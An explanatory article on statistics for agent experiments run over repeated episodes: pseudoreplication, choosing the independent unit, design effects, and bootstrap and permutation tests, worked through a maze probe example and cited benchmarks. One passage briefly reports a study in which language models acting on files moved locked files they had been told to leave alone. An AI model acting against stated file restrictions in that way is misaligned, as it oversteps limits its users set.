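# Statistical inference for agents run over repeated episodes: episode-level bootstrapping and shuffled future-decision mappings

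## What a repeated-episode experiment records

Researchers often study an artificial agent by running it many times. The agent may be a language model that issues commands to a computer, or a small neural network that plays a puzzle game. In each run, it starts in some situation and picks one action after another until the run ends. The experimenter then resets the situation and starts the agent again. A few dozen runs can produce thousands of recorded choices, and most of the statistical difficulty is in working out which claims those choices support and how strongly.

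Suppose a researcher runs one trained agent in 8 simulated mazes, 10 times in each. In every run, the agent turns left or right at 25 junctions, so the log holds 8 × 10 × 25 = 2,000 choices. Shortly before each junction, the researcher saves the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes in choosing an action. A small model fitted on other runs uses these numbers to predict which way the agent will turn. It predicts 1,200 of the 2,000 turns correctly, an accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. In her draft, she reports "accuracy 0.60, n = 2,000", with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

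The 0.60 is fine, but n is wrong because the observations depend on one another. An agent that goes astray at the third junction may still be astray at the twenty-fifth, and one maze's layout may make the agent easy to predict on all ten runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes the same mistake in network research. Someone simulates a million data packets in a single run, writes n = 10⁶, and gets a tiny standard error, even though the run is only one experimental unit. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for counting dependent observations as if they were independent experiments. Krishnamachari warns that the resulting confidence intervals can be off by more than an order of magnitude.

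*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, reports that trials within a session are less independent for agents than for human participants, because an agent that has its own past actions in its context readily settles into a repeated policy. The correlation between trials exceeded 0.3 in 23.5% of the benchmark's tests on proportions, compared with 1.6% for an agent that responded at random.

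Whole runs in the same world also resemble each other. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can discover the equations behind simulated systems. Two inexpensive models were each run three times on each of 80 systems. When a model's first run on a system succeeded, 49 of 70 later runs also succeeded (70%), compared with 16 of 250 (6%) when the first run failed. For two stronger models on 20 of the systems, the figures were 85% and 30%. Another run in the same world therefore adds some new evidence but partly repeats what the first run showed.

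### Environments, episodes and decisions

Each maze is an environment, meaning a task, level, template or simulated world in which the agent runs, possibly many times. The usual software convention comes from Gymnasium, an open-source library (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024). Its reset function puts the environment in an initial state to begin an episode. Only its step function, which carries out one action, advances the simulation. An episode is one run of the agent from reset to end, and its full record of observations, actions and results is a trajectory. A decision is one choice of action within an episode.

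Towers and colleagues distinguish two ways an episode can end. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task, while truncation comes from a time limit. An analyst should know which of them ended the episodes in a log, because termination usually produces episodes of unequal length, and a plain average over decisions then gives long episodes more weight than short ones. The maze episodes all have 25 decisions, so a plain average weights them equally.

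Theoretical papers use compact notation for such a log. In *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (2026), K episodes of fixed length T give n = KT records, each containing a state, an action and the next state. For the mazes, K is 80, T is 25 and n is 2,000. This notation doesn't show that ten episodes share a maze.

| Level | Number in the maze log | What everything inside one unit shares |
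|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 1 | The network's weights, with whatever habits training left in them |
| Environment | 8 | The layout of one maze |
| Episode | 80 (10 per environment) | One history of earlier turns |
| Decision | 2,000 (25 per episode) | |

Every row except the last produces clusters, which are groups of observations that tend to agree because they share causes. Real logs can have more levels than this. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), an evaluation of models that predict how a scene will continue, has 27,000 trials in 4,425 runs, which come from 704 videos of 352 actors. The *Unsatz* systems fall into 20 domains of four systems each, which adds a level above the environment.

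### Three things a seed can fix

A seed is the number that fixes the random draws of a run. "We ran five seeds" can describe at least three different experiments, and researchers do not always specify which one they ran.

A seed may determine the whole environment or only part of it. In *Unsatz*, each new seed generates a new system of equations, so five seeds would give five systems. Under the Gymnasium convention described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the experimenter passes the seed to the reset function, and it controls the environment's random draws, which may set only the starting position. The textbook recommends saving the seed and the environment version with every run.

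The seed may instead fix the agent's sampling. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs of the same task can differ even if the world is identical. *SciLENS* (2026), a system of agents that gather evidence from scientific literature, reports means and standard deviations over five runs whose seeds govern this sampling. The model that grades the answers is held deterministic, so the standard deviation describes how much the agents' sampling changes the score on those particular tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and cautions that a reported improvement of two or three percentage points may be noise.

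The third possibility is the training run, where the seed sets, for example, the network's initial weights. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of recurrent network five times to store an agent's past results and guide its later choices. When they moved the stored records to new positions without altering them, between 54% and 80% of the later decisions changed, depending on the fit. Training only one network would have given a single value from that range and no evidence of the variation between fits.

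Even a recorded seed does not guarantee a repeatable run, because parallel computation on graphics processors can introduce variation that the seed does not control. Krishnamachari also advises using separate random streams for the world and the agent. If the world and the agent share a stream, two agents that draw from it at different rates soon face different worlds, and comparing them is no longer like for like.

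The maze log has eight world seeds, 80 sampling seeds and one training seed. It therefore provides some evidence about other runs and a little about other mazes, but no direct evidence about an agent trained from a different seed, however the researcher analyses the log.

### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

Suppose the researcher could repeat her experiment thousands of times, with new mazes and runs each time. The accuracy might be 0.60, then 0.57, then 0.64. The distribution of these values is the sampling distribution of the accuracy, and its standard deviation is the standard error. She has only one experiment, so she must estimate the standard error from the variation within it.

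*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formulas for tests of language models, treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger unseen population. If each answer is scored right or wrong, and a proportion p of n independent questions is answered correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.60 and n = 2,000, this is 0.011. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.579 to 0.621, which is where the draft's two points came from. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.

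All of this assumes independent draws, but the 2,000 decisions are not independent. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The maze interval should widen by an amount that depends on how strongly decisions in the same cluster agree. The design effect summarises this widening.

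A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The null hypothesis is the default claim that there is no effect, for instance that the saved activations carry no information about the next turn. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a large one is not evidence for it, because the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. With enough data, even a trivial effect yields a small p-value, so Krishnamachari recommends reporting the size of the effect and its interval first, with the p-value as support.

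### Probes and activation patching

The small model in the maze experiment is a probe, a model fitted to predict something from another model's internal activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would step there again in the episode and, if so, from which direction. They fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. An 8 × 8 board gives 64 such predictions at every time step, so the nominal sample size in a study like this is much larger than the number of episodes.

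A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. It may still overstate what the agent has computed, because a probe can compute the answer from a description of the board. Bush and colleagues therefore fitted comparison probes on the raw board, and the probes on the agent's activations did far better.

Activation patching goes further: the researcher replaces an internal activation with one taken from another run and observes whether the output changes. If it does, that internal state influences the output. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with language models that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. They took two histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, ran the model on the unlocked version, and patched in activations from the locked version. Their measure is the recovered fraction,

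R = (patched output − unlocked output) / (locked output − unlocked output),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it reproduces the full difference between the two histories. For the command to move the file, patching the positions that held the history recovered up to 0.57 in one model. When they asked the same model whether the file was locked, its answer depended mostly on the positions of the question itself.

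The study also shows why the distinction between presence and influence matters, since an accurate readout of a file's state, even one with a narrow interval, did not guarantee that the model's action respected that state. Where a file's lock had not changed since the history last stated it, the model's answers separated locked from unlocked files almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Mouseli and Moayedi computed a 95% interval of 0.98 to 0.99 by resampling whole episodes. Yet when the model acted without reasoning first, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were at files that the history had last stated were locked, and that still were.

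### Two questions about one number

Even without any patching, the maze researcher still needs to determine how uncertain her 0.60 is and whether it would have been as large if the recorded state had been unrelated to the particular decision that followed.

The first calls for an interval, and the second for a permutation test. The test uses the future-decision mapping, which pairs each recorded state, memory or outcome with the decision the agent takes later. She shuffles these pairings many times and recomputes the accuracy each time. The permutation p-value is based on how often the shuffled accuracy is at least as high as the real one. Some agent studies already report both kinds of result. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), which branches several continuations from a shared opening, reports bootstrap intervals for its average scores and permutation tests for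 the differences between sibling branches. For both, it treats the whole branched tree from one seed as the unit.

A probe that has learned only the agent's habits in each maze can be mistaken for one that has learned about particular turns. For example, an agent might prefer left in four mazes and right in the other four, and follow its preference at 60% of junctions, more or less at random. If the activations reveal only which maze the agent is in, the probe predicts "left" throughout the first four mazes and "right" throughout the rest, and scores about 0.60 in each. Because accuracy varies so little between mazes, even an interval that fully accounts for the clusters will be narrow and entirely above 0.50. But if the researcher shuffles the states among the junctions of each maze, the predictions and accuracy don't change.

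Suppose instead that the agent turns left half the time in every maze, and that the probe's accuracy is 0.90 in two mazes and 0.50 in the other six. The average is again 0.60. Shuffling within mazes now lowers the accuracy to about 0.50, with most shuffles between 0.48 and 0.52, so the permutation p-value is very small and the link between state and decision is real. But 0.60 is still a very uncertain estimate of the probe's average accuracy across mazes in general. Another eight mazes might include none where the probe works, or four, and the average would then be 0.50 or 0.70.

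## Deciding what counts as one independent observation

In the maze log, n could be 2,000 decisions, 80 episodes, 8 mazes or 1 trained agent. The right choice depends on what the researcher wants to claim. She can work it out in four steps, preferably before she sees the results.

1. State the population the claim refers to. "The probe predicts this agent's turns in these eight mazes" is narrower than "the probe predicts this agent's turns in mazes from this generator", which covers mazes that nobody has run.
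2. List every source of randomness. Here they are the generator that drew the mazes, the starting positions, the agent's sampling of actions, the training run, and the choice of runs for fitting the probe.
3. Mark the sources that several observations share. In the maze log, these are each episode's history, each maze's layout, and the one network and probe behind every decision.
4. Choose the highest level that the claim treats as sampled. A level counts as sampled if the units in the log stand in for similar ones that the researcher did not observe.

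She has to go to the highest such level because everything beneath it changes together. If the generator had drawn a different third maze, all 250 decisions recorded there would have changed, so they count as one draw for a claim about the generator's mazes.

### Three claims from one log

Suppose the researcher's claim is only about these eight mazes. Any repetition of her experiment would use the same eight, so the differences between them add nothing to her uncertainty. The mazes are then strata, groups that together make up the whole population and that every sample includes. Only the runs would be new, so the episode is the independent unit, with ten in each stratum. This assumes that runs in the same maze vary. If her software fixes both the starting position and the agent's sampling, all ten runs in a maze will be identical.

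For a claim about new mazes of the same kind, the maze is the unit, and she has eight. More runs would make the estimate of each maze's accuracy more precise, but even with a thousand runs per maze she would still have eight mazes. "Of the same kind" also needs a definite meaning. If a generator produced the mazes from random world seeds, the population is whatever that generator produces. If she picked the eight mazes by hand, her interval depends on the assumption that they resemble a random draw, which she can't confirm from the log.

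She might also want to say that agents trained this way encode their next turn in their activations. That claim covers agents from other training runs, so each training run counts as one observation, and she has only one. Variation between runs can't be estimated from a single run, so no method can compute a confidence interval for this claim from her log. Xu and colleagues found that the differences between runs can be large. She can train more agents and fit a probe to each, or she can limit her claim to this network.

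### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984) coined the term "pseudoreplication" in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. One of his examples asks whether maple leaves decompose at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres in a lake. An ecologist fills 16 mesh bags with leaves and places eight at a single spot at each depth. A month later, a significance test finds a difference. The test is valid evidence that the two spots differ, but it cannot support a conclusion about depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. If the ecologist had spread the bags over eight locations at each depth, the locations would have been the experimental units and the bags only measuring instruments.

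Hurlbert formally defines pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment effect with an error term that does not suit the hypothesis. The fault lies in the combination of design and analysis, since the same 16 bags would be adequate for a claim about the two spots. He examined 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

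A researcher who compares two training methods by training one network with each and running both for a thousand episodes is using the same design as the leaf-bag experiment. A significant result shows that these two networks differ, but it doesn't show that the training methods caused the difference, because two networks trained with the same method might differ as much.

Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, lists three common forms of the error: simple, temporal and sacrificial. The leaf bags are a simple case because each treatment has only one real unit. Temporal pseudoreplication counts successive measurements of one unit as replicates, much like counting the 25 decisions of an episode separately. In the sacrificial form, the experiment has real replicates, but the analyst pools their measurements and loses the distinction between replicates, as in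 the maze draft, which pooled 80 episodes into 2,000 decisions.

### How the units were sampled and how treatment was assigned

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to cluster should depend on whether researchers sampled whole clusters from a population that contains others they didn't observe, and whether they assigned treatment to whole clusters. If they did neither, they should not adjust for clustering, even if doing so would change the standard error. A common justification for clustering is that outcomes within a group are correlated, but in a study of wages and education, that would justify clustering by age cohort as readily as by state.

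Abadie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population of 10 million units in 100 equal clusters. A coin flip decides whether each unit receives a treatment. The treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. In one random sample of 1% of all units, the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004. Across 10,000 such samples, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect about 95% of the time, while the clustered intervals contained it more often than that.

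The effect varies widely between clusters, but every sample includes all 100 of them in nearly the same proportions, so the positive and negative effects cancel each time. If the 100 clusters were instead a small random sample from many thousands, the next sample might contain 60 with a positive effect, and the clustered standard error would be appropriate. The data file could be identical in both cases, which is why Abadie and colleagues hold that one cannot choose the level of clustering from the data alone.

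In general, when an experiment compares conditions, the unit can't be finer than the level at which the researcher assigned them. Suppose the maze researcher tests a memory module. If she flips a coin before each episode to decide whether the agent gets it, the episode can serve as the unit for a claim about these eight mazes. If she instead switches the module on in four mazes and off in the other four, differences between the two sets of mazes mix with the module's effect, so the maze is the unit even for a claim about these eight.

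Always using the highest level can be needlessly conservative. In the simulation, it made the interval 25 times too wide, which would hide most real effects. A cautious analyst might still prefer it, and a 2015 survey by Cameron and Miller, quoted by Abadie and colleagues, recommends roughly this approach until the clusters become too few.

However, the unit in the four-step procedure is the highest level treated as sampled in the claim, which may be lower than the highest level in the log. Treating the maze as the unit would make the interval too wide for a claim about these eight mazes, but not for a claim about new mazes, where the interval should include the luck of which mazes the generator drew. If the generator can produce only twelve mazes and she has run eight of them, the conventional formula overstates her uncertainty about all twelve, because it assumes that the sampled clusters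 are a tiny fraction of all clusters. She can't use the narrow interval for her eight mazes to support a conclusion about mazes in general.

### Repeated seeds and paired conditions

Two recent studies of coding agents ran every task three times and treated the task as the independent unit. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether an agent remembers what it learned in earlier sessions on a software project. Each of its 60 "traps" ends in a session that the agent can complete reliably only by using information from earlier ones. Each trap was run with three seeds, which set the random choices of the surrounding software, such as task order, but the hosted model's output could also vary independently of the seed. Each memory system therefore has 180 results, but Singh counts 60 units. A hybrid memory passed 95 of the 180, and a simpler system that stores events word for word passed 89.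 A permutation test that exchanged the two systems' labels one trap at a time gave p = 0.518, while a test on the pooled results gave p = 0.405.

Even with the correct unit, the result can depend on how the analysis combines repeated runs. In a later comparison on the same traps, a commercial memory service passed 97 and the word-for-word system passed 82. The test by trap gave p = 0.027. When Singh reduced each trap to the majority result of its three runs, p rose to 0.219, and he did not conclude that the service was better.

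Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, compared agents that had their usual tools with agents that could only run code. They state that "the unit of inference is the task, not the seed." For each task, they averaged the three runs under each condition and subtracted one average from the other. They based the interval on these differences, one per task.

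This is a paired design, and it helps because hard tasks tend to be expensive under both conditions. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the more closely the two conditions rise and fall together across tasks, the smaller it becomes. Yang and colleagues report that pairing made several of their main comparisons significant. They also point out that costs vary between tasks by about ten times the standard error of the paired difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with 100 tasks the standard error of any mean is a tenth of the standard deviation behind it.

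The study's 100 repository tasks come from eight software projects, with 25 each from Django and Sphinx. Each task can reasonably count as one independent observation for a claim about similar tasks in these projects. For a claim about coding agents in other projects, each project would count as one observation, so the sample size would be eight.

The maze researcher could also pair her observations by running a second agent from the same 80 combinations of maze and starting position. She would then have 80 differences for a claim about these mazes, or eight average differences, one for each maze, for a claim about new ones. The seeds she reuses must fix the environment. Reusing a seed that fixes only the agents' sampling achieves little, because two different agents soon make different choices.

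### Crossed designs and all-pairs comparisons

So far the levels have been nested, with each decision belonging to one episode and each episode to one maze. If the researcher trains five networks and runs each in all eight mazes, networks and mazes are crossed. The 40 combinations are not 40 independent units, because a hard maze lowers the accuracy of all five networks and a weak network does badly in all eight mazes. A claim about retrained networks in these mazes rests on five independent units, and a claim about these five networks in new mazes rests on eight. If she wants to generalise to both retrained networks and new mazes, her analysis must represent both sources of variation, for instance by resampling networks and mazes separately.

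Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, shows how much this choice can matter for a single statistic. The data are the results of 134 agent configurations on the same 500 software-repair tasks. Of the 8,911 pairs of configurations, 15.9% are near ties, meaning that the two scores are within five percentage points of each other.

| What the claim treats as sampled | What the analyst resamples | Width of the 95% interval, in percentage points |
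|---|---|---|
| Nothing: these configurations on these tasks | Nothing | No interval, since 15.9% is exact |
| Tasks | Individual tasks | 2.08 |
| Tasks, grouped by software project | The 12 projects | 2.38 |
| Configurations | Configurations | 4.35 |
| Configurations and projects | Both, separately | 4.82 |

Treating the 8,911 pairs as independent gives an interval only 1.52 points wide. But each configuration appears in 133 pairs, so one unusual score shifts all 133 comparisons. Intervals that allowed for this were 2.35 to 2.86 times as wide, depending on the method.

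We can't check which interval is correct on a leaderboard, because nobody knows the population its entries came from, so Huang also used a model with a known answer. Each entry is independently 1 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0, and a pair matches if its two values are equal, which happens 68% of the time. With 40 entries there are 780 pairs, and the nominal 95% interval that treats pairs as independent contained the true value only 30.7% of the time. With 160 entries and 12,720 pairs, this fell to 15.7%. When Huang replaced the pairs with the same number of independent ones, coverage was 95%.

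Treating pairs of entries as independent understates the error in the matching rate, and more data makes this worse. With M entries, the variance of the matching rate is about 4ζ/M, where ζ measures how much entries differ in their tendency to match others. The calculation for independent pairs divides by the number of pairs, M(M − 1)/2, so its intervals shrink much faster than the real error. At 160 entries, the real standard error is about 0.038, but this calculation gives about 0.004.

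Even the configuration may be too fine a unit, because several entries on a leaderboard may use the same language model. Huang could not group the entries by model because 43 of the 134 had no model label.

### Shared templates and shared openings

Environments that look separate in a log may be near-duplicates. If the eight mazes were two layouts with four colour schemes each, a claim about new layouts would have only two independent observations. Lencevicius (2026) faced this problem in *When the Harness Decides Success*, which uses generated episodes to test what happens when an agent loses its older context. A generator drew 200 templates and made eight versions of each, varying details such as whether the agent could look up a lost fact again. The analysis resamples whole templates, keeping the eight versions of each together. Every context-handling method ran on the same episodes, so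 the comparisons between methods are paired.

Templates that shared a setting turned out not to be independent either. When Lencevicius repeated the experiment with a second language model, the model occasionally refused to continue. The refusals involved 14 templates, 13 of them set in a biological sample bank. Resampling templates is adequate for a claim about more templates from this generator, which would reuse the same settings, but a claim about new settings would require resampling whole settings.

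Runs can also be dependent because they share the same earlier steps. In the *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, each of 16 openings leads to nine endpoints, so every model has 144 results. One model, deepseek-v4-pro, often committed to a group of tools during the opening and kept using it in every branch. Its branches from the same opening therefore tended to succeed or fail together, so the 144 results represent 16 independent observations.

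Branching is still useful for comparing what happens after the fork. Two branches with the same opening form a pair, and the study's permutation test swaps their results within each opening. Even with only 16 openings, deepseek-v4-pro's results differed clearly between branches where the reliable tools changed and branches where they stayed the same (p = 0.0006 for a return to earlier tools and 0.00006 for a change to new ones). However, extra branches add little information about the model's average performance, because they all start from whatever the agent settled on in the same 16 openings.

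## How much correlated decisions shrink the evidence

The standard error of 0.011 for the maze log is based on the assumption that decisions are independent. The researcher can derive the correct figure from the ordinary rule for the variance of a sum.

### The design effect

Take one cluster of m observations, each with variance σ², and suppose that any two of them have correlation ρ. This ρ is the intraclass correlation. The variance of their sum contains m variances of σ² each and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, because every observation pairs with m − 1 others. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's mean:

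[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With C independent clusters of the same size, the overall mean is the average of C such means, so its variance is C times smaller. Writing n = Cm for the total number of observations,

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor σ²/n is the variance for independent observations, so the bracket is the design effect. It equals 1 when ρ = 0 and m when ρ = 1, where each cluster provides only as much information as a single observation. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would produce the same standard error.

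A small correlation can produce a large design effect when clusters are large. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes teaching groups of 20 learners with an intraclass correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so a trial needs almost twice as many learners. In clusters of 250, the same correlation would give a design effect of 13.45. As the cluster size m grows, the variance of the mean approaches ρσ²/C, so beyond some point only adding clusters helps much.

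Decisions close together in an episode probably agree more than distant ones. For clusters of equal size, the formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Unequal clusters need a correction, which Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give as

1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ,

where m̄ is the average cluster size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by m̄. They recommend allowing for unequal sizes once CV exceeds 0.23. For episodes that average 25 decisions with ρ = 0.20, a CV of 0.5 raises the design effect from 5.8 to 7.05.

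### Decisions within episodes within mazes

The maze log has clusters inside clusters, so the researcher splits the variance into three parts. She scores each decision 1 if the probe predicted it correctly and 0 otherwise. With an accuracy of 0.60, the total variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Each score is then

score = 0.60 + maze effect + episode effect + remainder.

Suppose 5% of the variance lies between mazes, 15% between episodes in the same maze, and 80% between decisions in the same episode. The contribution of each part to the variance of the mean shrinks only with the number of mazes, episodes, or decisions sampled, respectively.

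| Source | Variance | Separate draws | Contribution to the variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012 | 8 | 0.012 / 8 = 0.001500 |
| Episodes | 0.15 × 0.24 = 0.036 | 80 | 0.036 / 80 = 0.000450 |
| Decisions | 0.80 × 0.24 = 0.192 | 2,000 | 0.192 / 2,000 = 0.000096 |
| Total | 0.240 | | 0.002046 |

The standard error depends on which of these contributions the claim includes:

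- If she treats all decisions as independent, it is √(0.24 / 2,000) = √0.000120 = 0.011.
- For a claim about these eight mazes, the maze effects are fixed and drop out, which leaves √(0.000450 + 0.000096) = √0.000546 = 0.023.
- For a claim about new mazes, all three parts count, and it is √0.002046 = 0.045.

For new mazes, the design effect is 0.002046 / 0.000120 = 17.05, and the effective sample size is 2,000 / 17.05, or about 117. Differences between mazes account for only 5% of the variance between scores but 73% of the variance of the mean. Even a 5% share means that the probe's accuracy varies from maze to maze with a standard deviation of √0.012, or 11 percentage points.

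The correlations between decisions give the same design effect. Two decisions in the same episode share a maze effect and an episode effect, so their correlation is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. Two decisions from different episodes in one maze share only the maze effect, so their correlation is 0.05. Each decision is correlated with 24 others in its own episode and 225 in the maze's other nine episodes, so the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.20 + 225 × 0.05 = 17.05.

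An analyst who treats the 80 episodes as independent clusters and ignores the mazes would calculate a design effect of 1 + 24 × 0.20 = 5.8 and report a standard error of 0.026. That would be correct if each episode had a different maze. With only eight mazes in her log, 0.026 is slightly too large for a claim about those mazes and far too small for a claim about new ones.

With the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side, the interval for new mazes runs from about 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 in the draft. The wider interval is still somewhat too narrow, because eight mazes give only a rough estimate of the standard error.

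### Spending a budget

The same three terms show what a larger experiment would buy. The standard errors here are for a claim about new mazes.

| Design | Decisions | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current: 8 mazes, 10 episodes, 25 decisions | 2,000 | 0.001500 + 0.000450 + 0.000096 | 0.045 |
| Twice the decisions per episode | 4,000 | 0.001500 + 0.000450 + 0.000048 | 0.045 |
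| Twice the episodes per maze | 4,000 | 0.001500 + 0.000225 + 0.000048 | 0.042 |
| Twice the mazes | 4,000 | 0.000750 + 0.000225 + 0.000048 | 0.032 |
| 80 mazes, one episode in each | 2,000 | 0.000150 + 0.000450 + 0.000096 | 0.026 |

The second row assumes that an episode's effect lasts through all 50 decisions. If the agent tends to recover from a bad start, longer episodes help slightly more. But no amount of running in the same eight mazes can bring the standard error below √0.0015 = 0.039.

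Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion for benchmarks that run each task several times. If the total number of runs is fixed, using as many different tasks as possible minimises the variance of the estimate. In their example, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, running 100 tasks four times gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times.

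That rule assumes that a new task costs no more than another run of an old one. If each new cluster costs c₂ to set up and each observation in it costs c₁, Rutterford and colleagues give the best number of observations per cluster as

(σ_w / σ_b) × √(c₂ / c₁),

where σ_w and σ_b are the standard deviations within and between clusters. For the mazes, let one observation be the accuracy over an episode. Within a maze, its variance is 0.036 + 0.192 / 25 = 0.0437, so the first factor is √(0.0437 / 0.012) = 1.9. If preparing a maze costs as much as running one episode, she should run about two episodes in each. Ten per maze would be the best choice only if a new maze cost as much as 27 episodes.

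With one episode per maze, however, she couldn't tell how much of the variation comes from the mazes and how much from the episodes, and she would need to know this to plan the next experiment.

### Estimating the parts from a pilot

With several episodes in each maze, she can estimate the three parts by working upwards from the decisions:

1. Compute the variance of the 25 scores in each episode, dividing by 24, and average over the 80 episodes. This estimates the decision part, 0.192 in the example.
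2. Compute the variance of the ten episode accuracies in each maze, dividing by 9, and average over the eight mazes. This should come to about 0.0437, which includes leftover noise from the decisions. Subtracting 1/25 of the first result leaves the episode part, 0.036.
3. Compute the variance of the eight maze accuracies, dividing by 7. This should come to about 0.0164. Subtracting 1/10 of the average from step 2, before its own subtraction, leaves the maze part, 0.012.

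Skipping the subtractions makes the clusters look more different than they are. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the task averages as the between-task variance, without subtracting the noise in those averages. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, their intraclass correlation for GPT-4o fell from 0.428 with two trials per question to 0.304 with 64. The missing subtraction alone would produce a similar fall, though they attribute it to regression to the mean. Starting from the 64-trial figure, skipping the subtraction would give about 0.48 with two trials and 0.40 with four, close to the 0.428 and 0.382 they report.

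If she needs only the standard error, she can skip the decomposition, divide the variance of the maze accuracies by the number of mazes, and take the square root: √(0.0164 / 8) = 0.045.

With eight mazes, though, the variance from step 3 is very uncertain. If maze accuracies follow a roughly normal distribution, 95% of such experiments would give a variance between 0.24 and 2.3 times the true one. The estimated maze part could then range from slightly below zero to 0.033, almost three times its true value, and the estimated standard error from 0.022 to 0.068. Analysts usually set a negative estimate to zero, but eight mazes can easily produce one even when their true accuracies differ substantially. The estimate of the episode part is much more precise, with a range of about 0.023 to 0.051, because it rests on 80 episodes.

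Medical researchers have the same problem. *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* repeats a warning from the statisticians Donner and Klar that an estimate from fewer than about 40 clusters may be unstable. Yet the average pilot for a cluster-randomised trial has only eight clusters, according to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*.

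A single pilot estimate is therefore a poor basis for a plan. Rutterford and colleagues describe a quick remedy, which is to assume a deliberately high intraclass correlation, but this can make the study larger than necessary. More formal methods assign a probability distribution to the correlation and calculate the resulting distribution of statistical power. The maze researcher can at least try several values for the maze part. With 16 mazes, a value of 0.005 would give a standard error of 0.024, and 0.033 would give 0.048.

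### How large the correction is in practice

Miller's clustered standard error needs no assumed value of ρ. It adds to the ordinary variance the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of scores in the same cluster:

SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j that share a cluster. If questions on the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises.

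On DROP, the reading test whose standard error roughly tripled, 9,622 questions share 588 passages. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On RACE-H, another reading test with about three questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the two standard errors, so it is about 9.3 for DROP, 3.5 for MGSM and 1.2 for RACE-H. If the clusters were of equal size, the intraclass correlations would be about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so DROP has both the largest clusters and the strongest agreement within them.

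For repeated attempts by an agent at the same question, Mustahsan and colleagues found intraclass correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA and between 0.50 and 0.74 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. They regard a high value as good because it means the agent consistently solves some questions and fails others. A high value also means extra attempts add little information about the average score. GPT-5 made 64 attempts at each of 86 medium-difficulty GAIA questions, 5,504 in all. With a correlation of 0.745, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.745 = 48, so the effective sample size is about 115. A general formula in the study, which assumes all attempts are independent, would give a margin of 1.3 percentage points. The reported interval has a margin of 9.3 points, which matches a calculation from the 86 question averages.

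### Variation from one run to the next

An agent's score can vary between runs even when the tasks stay the same. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. Depending on the configuration, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

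These standard deviations describe uncertainty about the same 500 tasks. The DeepSWE-preview model in the R2E-Gym framework solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces this uncertainty to 1.5 / √10 = 0.5 points. But as an estimate for new tasks of the same kind, a single run has a standard error of √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. Judging by the run-to-run standard deviation, roughly half of that variance lies between tasks, so averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error only to about 1.6 points.

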